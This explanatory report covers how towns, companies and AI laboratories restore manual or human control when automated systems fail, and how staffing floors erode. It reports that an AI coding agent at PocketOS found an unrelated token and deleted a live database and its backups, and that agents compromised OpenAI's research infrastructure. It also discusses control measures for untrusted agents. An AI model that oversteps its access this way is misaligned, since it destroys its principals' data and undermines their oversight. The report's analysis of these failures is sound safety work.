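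Nearly all of these organisations also managed with less output for a while. At the waterworks, lower output would increase the time margin. If the town could cut water use by a fifth as soon as the AI stopped, its 8 hours of stored water would last 10, and the 2-hour margin would double to 4. Few residents would see a 2 a.m. appeal to save water, so the town would do better to agree in advance with a few large customers, such as a laundry or a bottling plant, that they will stop drawing water when it calls.

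### Reasons to expect AI-run operations to do worse

Much of the published detail in these cases comes from the organisations themselves or from companies that sold them help, and organisations that recover well are more willing to talk about it. Norsk Hydro won praise for its openness, and its executives have told the story many times since. Even so, several of its plants stopped altogether, and in the worst days some executives feared that the backlog of orders would put the company out of business. If a smaller company had failed that way, its executives would probably have given few interviews about it.

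The British carmaker Jaguar Land Rover is a well-known counterexample. After an attack at the end of August 2025, it shut down production for about five weeks instead of running its factories on paper. A modern car factory needs thousands of parts to arrive in the right order, and people may be unable to coordinate that by hand at any useful speed. The shutdown therefore doesn't prove that workers had forgotten how to build cars. Nobody has counted how many organisations try manual operation and give up, so these cases can't provide a success rate.

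Most of the organisations had also run manually in the recent past. Ukraine's distributors still had their old switches, and many Irish hospitals were still using paper charts in 2021. Norsk Hydro's retirees were young enough to return to work in 2019. A plant that has run under an AI for twenty years may have no former manual operators able to return, and its newer equipment may have no manual controls.

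The software that failed in these cases also differed from an AI that runs operations, because people had still been making the important decisions and lost only the tools for carrying them out. In Ukraine, the attackers took away the means of closing breakers, but the dispatchers still understood how their grid was supposed to be connected. The workers at Cressona needed to know which die to use, and could find out by phoning the customer. When an AI has been deciding how to run the town's pumps and how much chlorine to add to muddy river water, the people taking over have to make those decisions as well as carry them out, and they can't get the answers from a customer.

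Losing only the AI would be easier in one respect, because these attacks also took out ordinary tools such as phones, email and order books. If the town's AI fails by itself, the operators may still have working screens, live readings and the old controller. With good displays, three people can do much more than they could with clipboards. This advantage disappears if the other software relies on the AI or has failed with it.

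Returning to normal may be harder, however. Maersk could wipe its computers and reinstall the same programs because they had been sound before the attack. If the town switches off its AI because the AI made dangerous decisions, reinstalling the same version would bring back the problem. The operators would have to keep running the plant until engineers had found the fault, fixed it and tested the result. Nobody would know on the first night how long that would take, so the town would need a roster it could keep extending.

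## Taking back software, vehicles, companies and AI laboratories

Staff at a software company have to take over through other computers, because there are no valves or breakers to work by hand. The same fault may have disabled those computers too. In some failures, a company with thousands of engineers has had to wait for a few of them to gain physical access.

### Facebook's disconnected engineers

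On 4 October 2021, Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp went offline around the world. *Incident Review For the Facebook Outage* (2021), by the website-monitoring company Catchpoint, reports that the first errors appeared before 16:00 UTC and that recovery began at 21:05, more than five hours later.

Facebook (2021) explained that the outage began during routine maintenance. A command meant to measure capacity on the network linking the company's data centres instead disconnected all the centres. A tool that should have blocked the command failed to do so because of a bug.

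Facebook's DNS servers, which translate names such as facebook.com into numerical addresses, then withdrew from the internet automatically because they couldn't reach the data centres. The servers still worked, but computers elsewhere on the internet couldn't find them. Many of the internal tools that engineers used to investigate outages depended on DNS, so they broke too. Facebook's "out-of-band" network, a separate connection for use when the main one fails, was also down.

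Facebook therefore sent engineers to the data centres. The company had made the buildings hard to enter and the equipment hard to modify, even with physical access, so it took extra time to get people working on the servers. Some journalists reported that employees' badges had stopped working, but Facebook attributed the delay to its security measures. The company considered slower recovery from a rare outage an acceptable tradeoff for better everyday security.

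Facebook needed a few people who knew the network, could enter the buildings and had permission to change the equipment. It had more than 60,000 employees at the time, and doubling that number would not have shortened the wait.

The recovery also needed people who knew how to restart the services. Power use at individual data centres had dropped by tens of megawatts, and bringing everything back at once could have damaged electrical systems or caused new crashes. Engineers had practised restarting in "storm" drills, in which Facebook takes a service or a whole region offline, though they had never practised losing the entire network between data centres. They restored the services without another large failure.

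### Repairing computers one at a time

Headcount mattered much more in the CrowdStrike failure of 19 July 2024. CrowdStrike, an American security company, sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. The company withdrew the update within an hour and a half, but many of the crashed machines couldn't stay running long enough to receive a correction. Somebody had to start each of these in a recovery mode and delete a file. If the disk was encrypted, that person also needed that machine's recovery key, and some organisations kept those keys on servers that had crashed too.

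Suppose a hospital has 2,000 crashed computers and each takes 15 minutes to repair. That is 500 hours of work, or five days for ten technicians working ten-hour days. Fifty people with printed instructions could do it in one day, much as Maersk's sales staff helped set up PCs. If the hospital knows which 80 computers its emergency department and intensive care unit need most, ten technicians can repair those in two hours.

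However, extra people help only if they have the recovery keys. If a hospital keeps its only list of keys on a crashed server, someone has to repair that server before the other forty-nine people can help.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

In April 2026, an AI agent destroyed production data at PocketOS, which sells software that car-rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. Jeremy Crane, the company's founder, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that some customers cannot operate without the software.

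*How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* (Aquino, 2026), an article for IBM, describes how, on 24 April, a coding agent deleted PocketOS's live database and its backup in nine seconds. The agent, made by Cursor and running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a test version of PocketOS's system when it ran into a login problem. It tried to solve the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider. To do this, it searched for a token, a string of characters that works like a password, and found one in an unrelated file. The token allowed almost any action, and Railway's system didn't ask for confirmation.

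Crane was already watching on his computer, so assembling a crew took no time. The time margin was still negative because the unexpected deletion finished before anyone could have understood and stopped it, so a second person at the next desk would not have helped.

Thirty hours later, Crane was still working to restore service. The backups had been on the same volume as the live data, so PocketOS rebuilt what it could by hand, according to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* (2026). Railway had at first indicated that it couldn't recover the data. On 27 April, three days after the deletion, Crane announced that Railway had recovered it, apparently in full (Tom's Hardware, 2026).

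PocketOS's staff did the manual rebuilding, but another company's staff made the most valuable repair. Neither group's headcount seems to be public. A company that depends on its cloud provider for this kind of repair needs a contract that sets the provider's response time.

Railway afterwards applied its 48-hour delay on deletions more widely. The delay gives a company up to two days to notice and reverse the kind of mistake that PocketOS had nine seconds to stop, so even staff who are asleep when it happens can help reverse it.

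Many companies rely on a person's approval to prevent this kind of damage but have practised much less for what happens if approval fails. *Human in the loop is not yet an AI agent recovery plan* (Faye, 2026) reports a survey of 25 technology and security leaders that the analyst firm theCUBE Research conducted for the AI Cybersecurity and Resilience Summit. None of the 19 leaders whose organisations regularly used agents let the agents take high-risk actions without human involvement. Only four of the 25 had tested an incident involving AI or agents, and 11 acknowledged gaps in their ability to reconstruct what agents had done.

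The 25 probably weren't a random sample, since people who answer surveys for a security summit may be better prepared than most. Even if they were, the true share that had run such a test could be anywhere from about 5% to 36%. The result is still a useful warning about approval rules. PocketOS had given its agent explicit safety rules, but it still needed a copy of the database afterwards.

### What independent access requires

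These failures make the earlier definition of independent access more specific. People need at least five things that keep working without the AI:

| Requirement | A failure that shows the need | What the waterworks could keep |
|---|---|---|
| Offline credentials | Maersk's login directory and its backups were destroyed | Local accounts on the pump controllers, with passwords on paper in a safe |
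| Separate communications | Facebook's backup network was down along with the main one | Radios, or phones on another network, with printed numbers |
| Physical entry | Facebook's engineers had to wait for secure access | Metal keys and controls that somebody on site can reset |
| Restorable backups | PocketOS's backups were on the same volume as its data | An unplugged copy that staff have restored successfully |
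| Authority to act | Google's data-centre staff couldn't find the procedure for buying diesel | A signed order allowing the shift to stop the AI, spend money and let helpers in |

A company can own all five and still fail if they share a hidden dependency, as Facebook's two networks evidently did. The only convincing check is to switch off the main system and see whether the backup works. The town could test its phones this way on any weekday morning.

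The PocketOS case adds a complication, because a password that lets people take over when everything else fails would also be very useful to a faulty or malicious AI. If the town saves its emergency password in a shared folder, an agent looking for a way around an error may find it. A password on paper in a safe is out of the agent's reach, but one careless or dishonest employee could still misuse it.

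The town could require two people to open the safe together to protect against misuse, but it would then need more key holders. At the 70% availability assumed earlier, four key holders are enough for a 99% chance of reaching one, but reaching two takes seven. An AI-run plant that adds a two-person rule without adding key holders may leave its night crew without access.

Restoring a backup requires someone who knows which copy is sound, how to load it and what has changed since it was made. At the waterworks, last month's pump settings may be wrong for the river's current conditions, so the person restoring them should be able to judge whether they are still suitable.

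### Waymo's remote staff in a blackout

Taking back a robotaxi fleet requires enough people as well as access, because hundreds of cars may need help at once. Waymo, which operates the largest fleet in the United States, has people who answer requests from its cars when the software can't determine what to do. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reported that about 70 of them were on duty worldwide on 17 February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000, or about one person for every 43 cars. The total workforce must be much larger, probably around 350 if Waymo employs the usual five people for each post.

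These people give the software advice, which it can accept or reject, but they don't drive the cars. If the software can't drive a car out of an intersection, somebody usually has to go there.

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes send a request for a person to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the requests surged, a backlog formed, and cars waiting for an answer added to the congestion.

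*San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that city officials used Waymo's data to count nearly 1,600 stops of at least two minutes. Other reports describe more than 1,500 stalled cars, but the same car could have stopped more than once. Waymo told California's regulator that a stop doesn't prove the car needed human help, since ordinary traffic can also hold it up.

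The fan-out formula shows how quickly 70 people can become too few. Suppose, with invented figures, that each request takes 30 seconds to answer. One person can then look after 43 cars if each runs for 21 minutes between requests, but only five if a blackout makes each car send a request after every two minutes of driving. Five hundred cars in that blackout would need 100 people, more than Waymo later had on duty for its whole fleet.

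The hotline for emergency services was overloaded too. City dispatchers called it 31 times, as KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reported, and one waited on hold for 53 minutes. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reported that Waymo's cars delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters responding to two fires, including the one at the substation. There may be other cases, because SFMTA, the city's transport agency, conceded that San Francisco's records are incomplete.

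Waymo's roadside staff and tow trucks retrieved 62 cars, and first responders moved two more, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). If each retrieval took 45 minutes including travel, ten people would need nearly five hours to retrieve all 62. More crews might not have cut that time in proportion. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, so crews may have to free them in a particular order.

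The fleet did have a safe state. Waymo eventually paused the service, directed its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to depots in waves. Parking the cars before the backlog formed would probably have needed far fewer people. This supports the view of Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety specialist, who told Fortune (2025) that the incident looked like an "operational management failure", not a software failure in the cars.

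Waymo has since made the cars less dependent on people during a blackout. It can now tell the whole fleet about a regional outage, so cars at dark signals don't need to send a request. This is better than hiring another hundred people who would usually have nothing to do. It may help much less in an earthquake, when cars encounter fallen bricks and closed bridges that no message has warned them about.

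Waymo also said it had improved its ability to add staff during major incidents, but its representative couldn't give a number at a city hearing in March. Senator Edward J. Markey's office asked seven self-driving companies how often remote staff intervene, and all seven refused to answer (*Remote Back Seat Operators*, 2026). Without that frequency, nobody outside the companies can calculate how many cars one person can safely cover.

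The ratio may also be changing. By June 2026, Waymo was recalling nearly 4,000 vehicles over a problem with construction zones (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). If 70 people were still on duty, each would have been covering 57 cars instead of 43. That could be safe on a normal day if the software had improved enough, but the minimum staffing depends on how many people are needed on an abnormal day.

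Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University, argued that the outage showed a need to regulate remote assistance, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). California already had one rule pending, and since July 2026 state law has required robotaxi companies to let first responders reach a human operator by phone within 30 seconds. The law lets each company decide how many operators it needs to meet that limit. An inspector can test compliance with a phone call, but a call on an ordinary day would show little about how the company would perform in a blackout. The limit also covers only the phone line, so a company could meet it by moving staff away from the cars' requests, which would leave more cars stuck in the road.

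### Taking back an AI laboratory

An AI laboratory would need to take back control from its own agents while they were writing much of its code and running many of its experiments. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes how the company had to do part of this after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. On 20 July 2026, it shut down the container service used for training, which runs programs in isolated compartments, and later restored it with more restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.

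This was a partial reversion at most. Some research continued, and OpenAI's use of coding agents kept growing through the summer. A laboratory that no longer trusted any of its agents would have more to do:

| Task | Who could do it | What they would need |
|---|---|---|
| Halt training and agents | Engineers who run the computing clusters, and technicians at the data centres | A list of everything running, and a way to cut power or network links on site |
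| Revoke credentials | Identity and security engineers | An administrator account that no agent has been able to use |
| Find out what agents changed | Security investigators and researchers who know the affected projects | Logs that agents can't edit |
| Restore trusted code and models | Build engineers, and programmers who can review code without AI | Offline copies from before the trouble began |
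| Keep essential customer services running | Reliability engineers, specialists in serving models, and support staff | A trusted older model and separate computers to run it |

An executive who can order all this also has to be reachable, since stopping a large training run is expensive and engineers may hesitate. The laboratory could avoid the delay by giving the engineers on shift that authority in advance.

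In the first few minutes, three of these people have to work at the same time: one on the clusters, one on credentials, and one who knows which keys the customer services depend on. If engineers stop the agents but leave their credentials valid, any copy they missed can keep working. If they revoke every credential at once, they may cut off customer services that use the same keys.

No published headcount for this was found for any laboratory, and OpenAI doesn't say how many people worked on its July recovery. In a hypothetical laboratory, filling one post for each of the five tasks around the clock would take 29 people, using the waterworks' allowance of 5.7 employees per post. That is few for a large laboratory, but the 29 would have to include enough people for each specialism.

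Reviewing code could take many more people. Suppose agents have made 6,000 changes since the last trusted copy, and a person can check 30 a day. The review would take one person 200 working days, or twenty people ten days. The laboratory can skip most of this review by going back to the trusted copy. But if nobody knows when the agents began to misbehave, the laboratory has to choose between an older copy that loses more work and a newer one that may contain the problem.

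A laboratory can usually pause its research, but its customers are harder to put off because some may be running essential services on its model. If the laboratory switches the model off, those customers must all begin their own reversions on the same night. A town whose waterworks relied on the model would be competing with the others for the same contractors and support line.

The laboratory's dependence on agents can grow within months. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimated that agents completed 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that people handed to them in October, up from 23% in March. If a laboratory handed over 1,000 such tasks a month, averaging three hours each, doing the agents' successful tasks by hand would have taken 690 hours in March, or about five people's working time, and 1,380 hours in October, or about ten people's. The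 real increase could be larger because researchers are likely to hand over more work as agents improve.

The 46% covers only tasks that people chose to hand over, not all research. OpenAI's September report gives a broader measure. By mid-August the company's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, up from less than one before June. OpenAI wouldn't necessarily need to quadruple its staff to work without agents, because an agent's eight hours may include failed attempts that a person wouldn't have made, and much of the extra work might never have happened without cheap agents.

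The skills people still practise probably matter more than the total number of staff. According to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of coding tasks for inference (running a finished model for its users). This is mildly reassuring, because the engineers who keep customer services going presumably still write most of that code themselves, so they are likely to be in practice when a laboratory needs them. People who used to watch training runs may be out of practice, but a laboratory can stop a training run and leave it stopped.

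Troubleshooting is a bigger concern. OpenAI's staff reported that agents are very good at fixing problems with its internal research systems. Several teams that held help sessions for researchers saw attendance fall in 2026, and one team ended its sessions to work on other improvements. Posts to one of the main internal support channels also declined. The researchers who stopped coming no longer learn how to fix things from the teams' experts, and after a shutdown everyone would need those experts' help at once. The experts themselves may still know the systems well because they build them, and they may be using their time better now.

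People also remain involved in the agents' longer tasks. Over the six months before the September report, they intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Steering an agent keeps a researcher familiar with the project, but it is weaker preparation for doing the whole task alone, just as approving pump settings is for a waterworks operator.

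### Handing the work to another AI

A laboratory or a waterworks could avoid much of this effort by switching to a different AI, which can take over thousands of small jobs without staff working night shifts.

OpenAI's experience in July and August suggests that restricting an AI system is less disruptive when other models can take its place. On 7 August, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model to more secure research environments because early evidence suggested the model might have critical cyber capabilities. In the following week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the reinforcement-learning work that OpenAI analysed, but researchers made up for about 85% of the drop by running other models. In July, by contrast, OpenAI shut down a service that its training depended on, and reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams reorganised their work.

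The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI also paused some training deliberately in July, and the August figures show which models researchers were training, not which agents were helping them. Still, it makes sense that replacing one model is easier than replacing the system that all the models run on.

A substitute can fail for the same reason as the original. It may come from the same developer and have the same flaw, run in the same data centre, or work under the conditions that led to the first failure. A second supplier protects against a fault in the first supplier's model, but not against a customer's badly managed credentials. If PocketOS had replaced Claude with another company's model on the morning of 24 April, the token would still have been in the file, and Railway would still have accepted the deletion without confirmation.

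Even a modest overlap between the two AIs' failures removes most of the substitute's theoretical benefit. Suppose the town's main AI fails on one night in a hundred, and so does the substitute. If the failures are independent, both fail together once in 10,000 nights. If one in five of the main AI's failures also disables the substitute, they fail together about once in 480 nights, or roughly every sixteen months.

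That is still about five times better than having no substitute, so the town may well want one. It should come from a different supplier, run on the town's own computers and have its own credentials. Engineers should test it on live data before it is needed, without letting it control the pumps. If the town suspects an intruder, or doesn't yet know why the first AI failed, people should run the plant until they have ruled out a cause that could also affect the substitute.

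The substitute AI reduces how often the town needs its crew, but not how many people it needs when both AIs are down. The crew would also get less practice from real failures, since the substitute would handle most of them. If nobody has to come in for a year or two, the town's finance committee may reasonably ask why it is still paying for the list.

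## How cost pressure reduces the number of people kept

Standby staff cost the town about the same every year, but their value shows only when the AI fails. After five years without a failure, the finance committee can reasonably ask what the town has received for its money. Anyone who proposes a cut can put an exact saving in next year's budget, while anyone who opposes it has to rely on an estimate of the losses from a failure that hasn't happened.

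The town can also cut staff so gradually that the cuts barely show. Fifteen people can cover the three posts day and night by working about 34 hours a week each on shift. With 14 people, each works 36 hours, with 12 it is 42, and with 10 it is 50. Each roster fills all three posts, so a manager who checks the shift plan sees no difference. But with fewer people, training days are cancelled, operators are tired, and there is nobody to call when two people are ill.

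### Drifting towards the limit

The best-known account of this process is *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), by the safety researcher Jens Rasmussen, which describes work as moving within a space that has three boundaries. Past one the company fails financially, past another the staff have more work than they will accept, and past the third the operation is no longer safe. Managers push for efficiency and workers look for ways to save effort, and both pressures move the work towards the safety boundary.

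Cost pressure can reduce staffing without anyone intending it. People constantly try small variations in how they work, which Rasmussen compared to the random jostling of gas molecules. If some variations cost less or take less effort, the work as a whole gradually shifts toward them.

Having several layers of protection makes the movement harder to notice, because removing one has no visible effect while the others still work. Rasmussen expected such defences to decay over time wherever cost pressure dominates. Whether one department's saving is safe also depends on what other departments have already given up. His example was the car ferry that capsized outside the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in 1987, killing 193 people. He traced the accident to separate decisions about the ship's design, its cargo, its passenger numbers, its timetable and its crew's working habits. The people who made them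 worked in different parts of the system and couldn't see how their choices would combine.

The same could happen at the waterworks. One manager cancels the backup phone contract because the on-call crew lives nearby. Another leaves two on-call jobs unfilled because the phones are reliable. Each decision is sensible if the other manager hasn't made theirs.

One objection is that drift is much easier to see after an accident. Rasmussen's examples, which also include Bhopal and Chernobyl, are disasters. An investigator who knows the outcome can find every earlier saving and arrange them so that they seem to lead to it. Many other organisations have presumably made similar savings without an accident, and nobody diagrammed their decisions. Rasmussen recognised part of this problem, noting that people hardly ever follow written rules exactly, so after an accident it is easy to find someone who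 broke one.

The objection is strong because, unless someone has measured the safety limit, a company drifting towards it looks just like one getting more efficient. Rasmussen's model therefore plausibly explains how a staffing minimum could erode, but it is weak evidence of how often this happens. Better evidence would come from tracking staffing for years at many similar plants, including those where nothing goes wrong.

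The objection doesn't undermine his preferred remedy, which was for organisations to identify the boundary, make it visible to the people working near it, and let them practise there. He thought just adding a safety margin would work less well, because people adapt and use it up. If a town adds a fourth operator as a precaution, that operator may be busy reading meters a year later.

### When keeping the crew pays

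Sometimes the decision to cut staff is a simple calculation. In an example with invented figures, a private company runs a town's waterworks and keeps 17 people, the number needed to fill three posts around the clock. Each costs $150,000 a year in pay and overheads, or $2.55 million in total. The AI has a 1% chance each year of failing seriously enough to need them, and having them there would then save the company $80 million in losses. The expected saving is $800,000 a year, less than the $2.55 million spent on staff.

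The pool is then worth 1% of $80 million, or $0.8 million a year, to the company, but cutting it would save $1.75 million a year.

Suppose the crew would also spare the public $400 million in illness, closed businesses and fire damage when the town has no safe water. The total gain is then 1% of $480 million, or $4.8 million a year, and the pool is well worth its cost. The company still cuts it because most of the benefit goes to other people.

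The company breaks even on the pool only if the yearly chance of failure is at least 3.2%. For the company and the public together, the break-even point is 0.53%. Between those two figures, the pool loses the company money but is worth keeping once the public's losses are counted, and nobody is likely to know the true chance well enough to settle the argument. The probability of twenty years without a failure is 82% if the yearly chance is 1%, and 90% if it is 0.5%. At 0.5% the pool costs slightly more than it saves, even counting the public's losses. The committee can therefore learn very little from a long quiet period about which side is right.

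Several things can change the company's decision:

| Situation | Yearly cost to the company | Yearly gain to the company | Does it keep the pool? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | $2.55 million | $0.80 million | No |
| Standby staff also do work worth 70% of their cost | $0.77 million | $0.80 million | Just |
| Insurance covers $60 million of the company's losses | $2.55 million | $0.20 million | No |
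| The insurer passes on all it saves when there is a crew | $2.55 million | $0.80 million | No |
| The company must pay for half the public's losses | $2.55 million | $2.80 million | Yes |
| The same, but the company has only $100 million to lose | $2.55 million | $1.00 million | No |

Giving operators useful everyday work is probably the most practical of these options. In quiet years, maintaining pumps and repairing valves covers most of the cost of employing them and keeps them familiar with the equipment. But they have to be free to drop this work at once, and they still need practice at running the plant. Managers will start to cancel that practice if the repairs become urgent enough.

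Ordinary insurance weakens a company's incentive to keep a crew unless the insurer charges less for a plant with a tested one. Even then, the insurer has no reason to offer a discount larger than the claims it expects to save, so the discount at most restores the incentive the company had without insurance. Liability for public harm is stronger because it makes the company consider losses it would otherwise ignore. In this example, liability has to cover at least 44% of those losses. It stops working when the possible harm exceeds the company's assets, since a bankrupt company can't pay the rest. Compulsory liability insurance could fill that gap if the insurer can tell whether the listed crew is capable.

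Competition, however, pushes companies to keep fewer people. A rival that cuts its pool saves $2.55 million a year and can bid less for the town's next contract. It also has a 90% chance of getting through ten years without a failure. If it does, the more careful company may have lost the contract by then, and nobody will have learned that the rival was taking a bigger risk. A chief executive who stays for five years has a 95% chance of leaving before a failure occurs.

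### One controller at night

Late on 1 July 2002, a Russian airliner and a cargo jet collided over Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people aboard. Controllers in Zurich were responsible for that airspace, and only one was working at the time.

According to the accident report by the BFU, Germany's air-accident investigation bureau, Zurich used to roster three controllers at night so that two could work while the third took a break. In quiet hours, that break had unofficially become a long one. When the company ran short of staff, it cut the roster to two, but the long breaks continued, so one controller worked alone for much of the night. Managers had known about this for years and tolerated it. According to *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, a case study by the US Federal Aviation Administration, working alone was normal because there was so little traffic at night.

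This resembles Rasmussen's account closely. The third controller had been a spare, so losing that person had no visible effect on an ordinary night.

On the night of the collision, technicians were working on the control centre's computers, which removed a visual warning that would have appeared about two and a half minutes before impact. The direct phone lines to neighbouring centres were off, and a backup phone system had a fault. An unexpected late flight meant the controller had to move between two screens and two radio frequencies. A controller in Karlsruhe saw the two aircraft converging and tried eleven times to phone Zurich, without success. The second Zurich controller was resting in a lounge out of earshot, and by the time the first controller realised he needed help, it was too late to call anyone.

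The BFU listed the failure to keep every open workstation staffed among the underlying causes. It also blamed unclear international rules on collision-warning systems. The airliner's system had told its pilots to climb, but they followed the controller's late instruction to descend. The BFU thought one controller could normally have handled three aircraft safely. Understaffing therefore contributed to the accident but does not fully explain it.

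The case is better evidence that staffing gradually declines than that managers cut it to save money. The company had recently left state funding and had to justify its finances, but the BFU attributed the smaller roster to a shortage of controllers, which was common across Europe. A shortage affects a staffing plan in much the same way as a deliberate cut. It also reduced refresher training from two courses a year to one, as one would expect when the remaining staff have to cover extra shifts.

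### A combined post at Reagan National

On 29 January 2025, an army helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. One controller was handling both aeroplanes and helicopters, jobs that are often separate. Early coverage pointed to a lack of staff. FLYING's *Abnormal ATC Staffing Conditions in Tower During D.C. Midair* reported on a leaked document that called the staffing "not normal". Walsh's *FAA Report Highlights Staffing Issues Amid Reagan National Midair Collision* cited 19 fully certified controllers in September 2023, against a target of 30.

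The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, came to a different conclusion about that night in its final investigation. Its chair, Jennifer Homendy, told Congress that the tower was below its overall staffing target but had enough people on duty (Homendy, 2026, *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*). The supervisor could have filled the two posts separately. Three certified controllers were on a break at the time, according to the NTSB.

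The combined post still mattered because it left one controller with 12 aircraft on his frequency ninety seconds before the collision. Separate posts would have divided them into seven aeroplanes and five helicopters. Some minutes earlier he had felt "a little overwhelmed" and had considered asking for help, but the traffic eased. The investigators concluded that the posts should have been separate, and that the helicopter might then have received a better warning. They also thought the supervisor, who was not covered by the controllers' rules on breaks, was probably less alert after more than four hours without adequate relief.

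Nobody could establish why the posts had been combined that day. In June 2024, the tower had stopped requiring a written reason.

NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* attributes the collision mainly to the FAA's decision to put a helicopter route so close to a runway's approach path, its failure to act on warnings, and its heavy reliance on pilots to see and avoid each other. It lists the tower team's workload as an additional cause. It also finds that the number of flights regularly strained the tower's workforce and made the airport less safe over time. A shortage of people did not force the supervisor to combine the posts that night, but years of strain may have made combining them seem normal.

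The case shows that headcounts can be misleading. The waterworks could have six qualified operators in the building and still have only one person to run the pumps and test the water.

### Ford's experienced engineers

In June 2026, news outlets reported that Ford had rehired 350 engineers after AI failed to maintain the quality of its cars. This is the most widely cited case of a company reversing course on AI, but that summary is misleading. Ford made the appointments over about three years, and they included new hires as well as returning staff, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Ford Rehires 350 Engineers After Finding AI Alone Wasn't Enough*. GoAuto adds that some were promotions. Ford told Fortune (2026) that it had hired more than 350 experienced specialists to work alongside newer staff and AI.

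It is also unclear how many of these people had lost their jobs because of AI. Charles Poon, a Ford vice president, said some of the most experienced engineers had left before the company could use their knowledge in its automated systems. Ford cut several hundred engineers and other salaried staff in June 2023, but Michigan Public's *Ford cutting several hundred white-collar jobs to reduce cost* (2023) linked those cuts to the move to electric vehicles.

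Still, Ford's admission is informative, because companies rarely say that they relied too much on automation. Poon said that Ford had mistakenly expected AI and a list of design requirements to be enough to produce a good car. FOX 2 Detroit's *Ford AI challenges* reported that the veterans now run compulsory weekly design reviews and have no daily production targets, which keeps production pressure from using up their time. Ford then ranked first among mainstream brands in J.D. Power's 2026 study of new-car quality, for the first time in 16 years, according to The Next Web's *Ford had to rehire 350 engineers* (2026). The engineers may well have helped, though a carmaker changes many other things in three years.

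*The Work AI Handed Back* (Illingworth, 2026) cites two surveys that suggest employers often reconsider AI-related job cuts. In June 2026, the recruitment company Robert Half found that 32% of US hiring managers had already rehired for a role they had cut because of AI. In an April 2025 survey by Orgvue, which sells workforce-planning software, 39% of business leaders said AI had led them to cut jobs, and 55% of that group (about 21% of all the leaders surveyed) admitted they had made wrong decisions about the cuts. Both companies benefit when employers worry about staffing mistakes. A wrong decision could also mean cutting the wrong people rather than too many, and refilling a role doesn't mean the same person came back.

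All this evidence concerns everyday work, where cutting too many staff soon causes obvious problems. Commonwealth Bank of Australia cut 45 customer-service jobs in 2025, saying that an AI voice bot had reduced calls. But according to Illingworth, the bank was paying overtime and putting team leaders on the phones, and it reversed the cuts. By contrast, if a waterworks cuts the standby staff who could run it by hand, there is no visible problem until the AI fails.

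### Finding the people again

A company that cuts too many staff may hope to rehire, as Ford did. Ford's recruits included former employees and people who had moved to its suppliers, according to Politis' *Ford Brings Back Veteran Human Engineers After AI Quality Systems Underdeliver*. Work elsewhere in the car industry had kept their skills current. Ford could also keep selling cars during the three years it took to find them.

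A town can't count on either advantage. If every waterworks in the region uses an AI, the neighbouring plants have no practised operators for the town to hire, and the retired ones get older every year. The town also needs its crew within hours.

Recruiting is slow even for an employer with money and a strong reason to hurry. At the time of the collision, Reagan National had 25 certified controllers available to work. A year later it had 20, even though its authorised number had risen from 28 to 30. Controllers with experience elsewhere still need time to qualify at a new tower. The controller who was handling the two aircraft had joined the FAA in 2016 and moved to the tower in October 2022, but he didn't qualify for the posts he was working until May 2024, 19 months after he moved. If a town's operators take that long to train, a decision this winter to rebuild the crew won't help until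 the summer after next.

### How a staffing floor wears down

Managers seldom abolish a staffing floor outright. More often they make a series of smaller changes, after each of which they can still make a true and reassuring statement:

| Route | What managers can truthfully report | What has changed |
|---|---|---|
| Waiver | The plant meets its licence conditions | The licence now allows two posts instead of three |
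| Combined posts | Somebody covers every post | One person covers two of them |
| Unfilled vacancies | The plan provides for 17 jobs | Only 12 people hold those jobs |
| Skipped drills | The town has a reversion plan | Nobody has tested it since the last AI update |
| Shared pool | A trained crew is on call | Nineteen other towns are relying on the same crew |
| Closed entry-level jobs | No operator has lost their job | Nobody is learning to replace them |

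The savings vary widely. Merging two of the town's three posts removes almost six people from the pool and saves about $0.86 million a year. A vacancy saves $150,000 a year, and nobody has to decide to cut the job because a manager only has to be slow to advertise it. Skipping a 72-hour drill saves only about $16,000 in operators' time and gives up the best evidence that the plan works.

Waivers are often reasonable when a regulator grants them, as some of the permissions for one-person trains may be. But a temporary waiver can become permanent after a few years without an accident, even though those years may be very weak evidence of safety. If the waiver expires, someone has to justify it again.

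Closing entry-level jobs takes longest to cause harm and is probably the hardest to reverse. An AI can do much of a beginner's work, so the employer saves money at once but runs short of experienced staff only when the veterans retire. Some companies are hiring more beginners instead. IBM said in February 2026 that it would triple its entry-level hiring in the United States, although its AI system already answers 94% of employees' personnel questions, as Illingworth reported. IBM is large and has many other uses for its recruits, but a waterworks with 17 operators may struggle to justify a trainee who has no routine work to do.

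### When fewer people is the right answer

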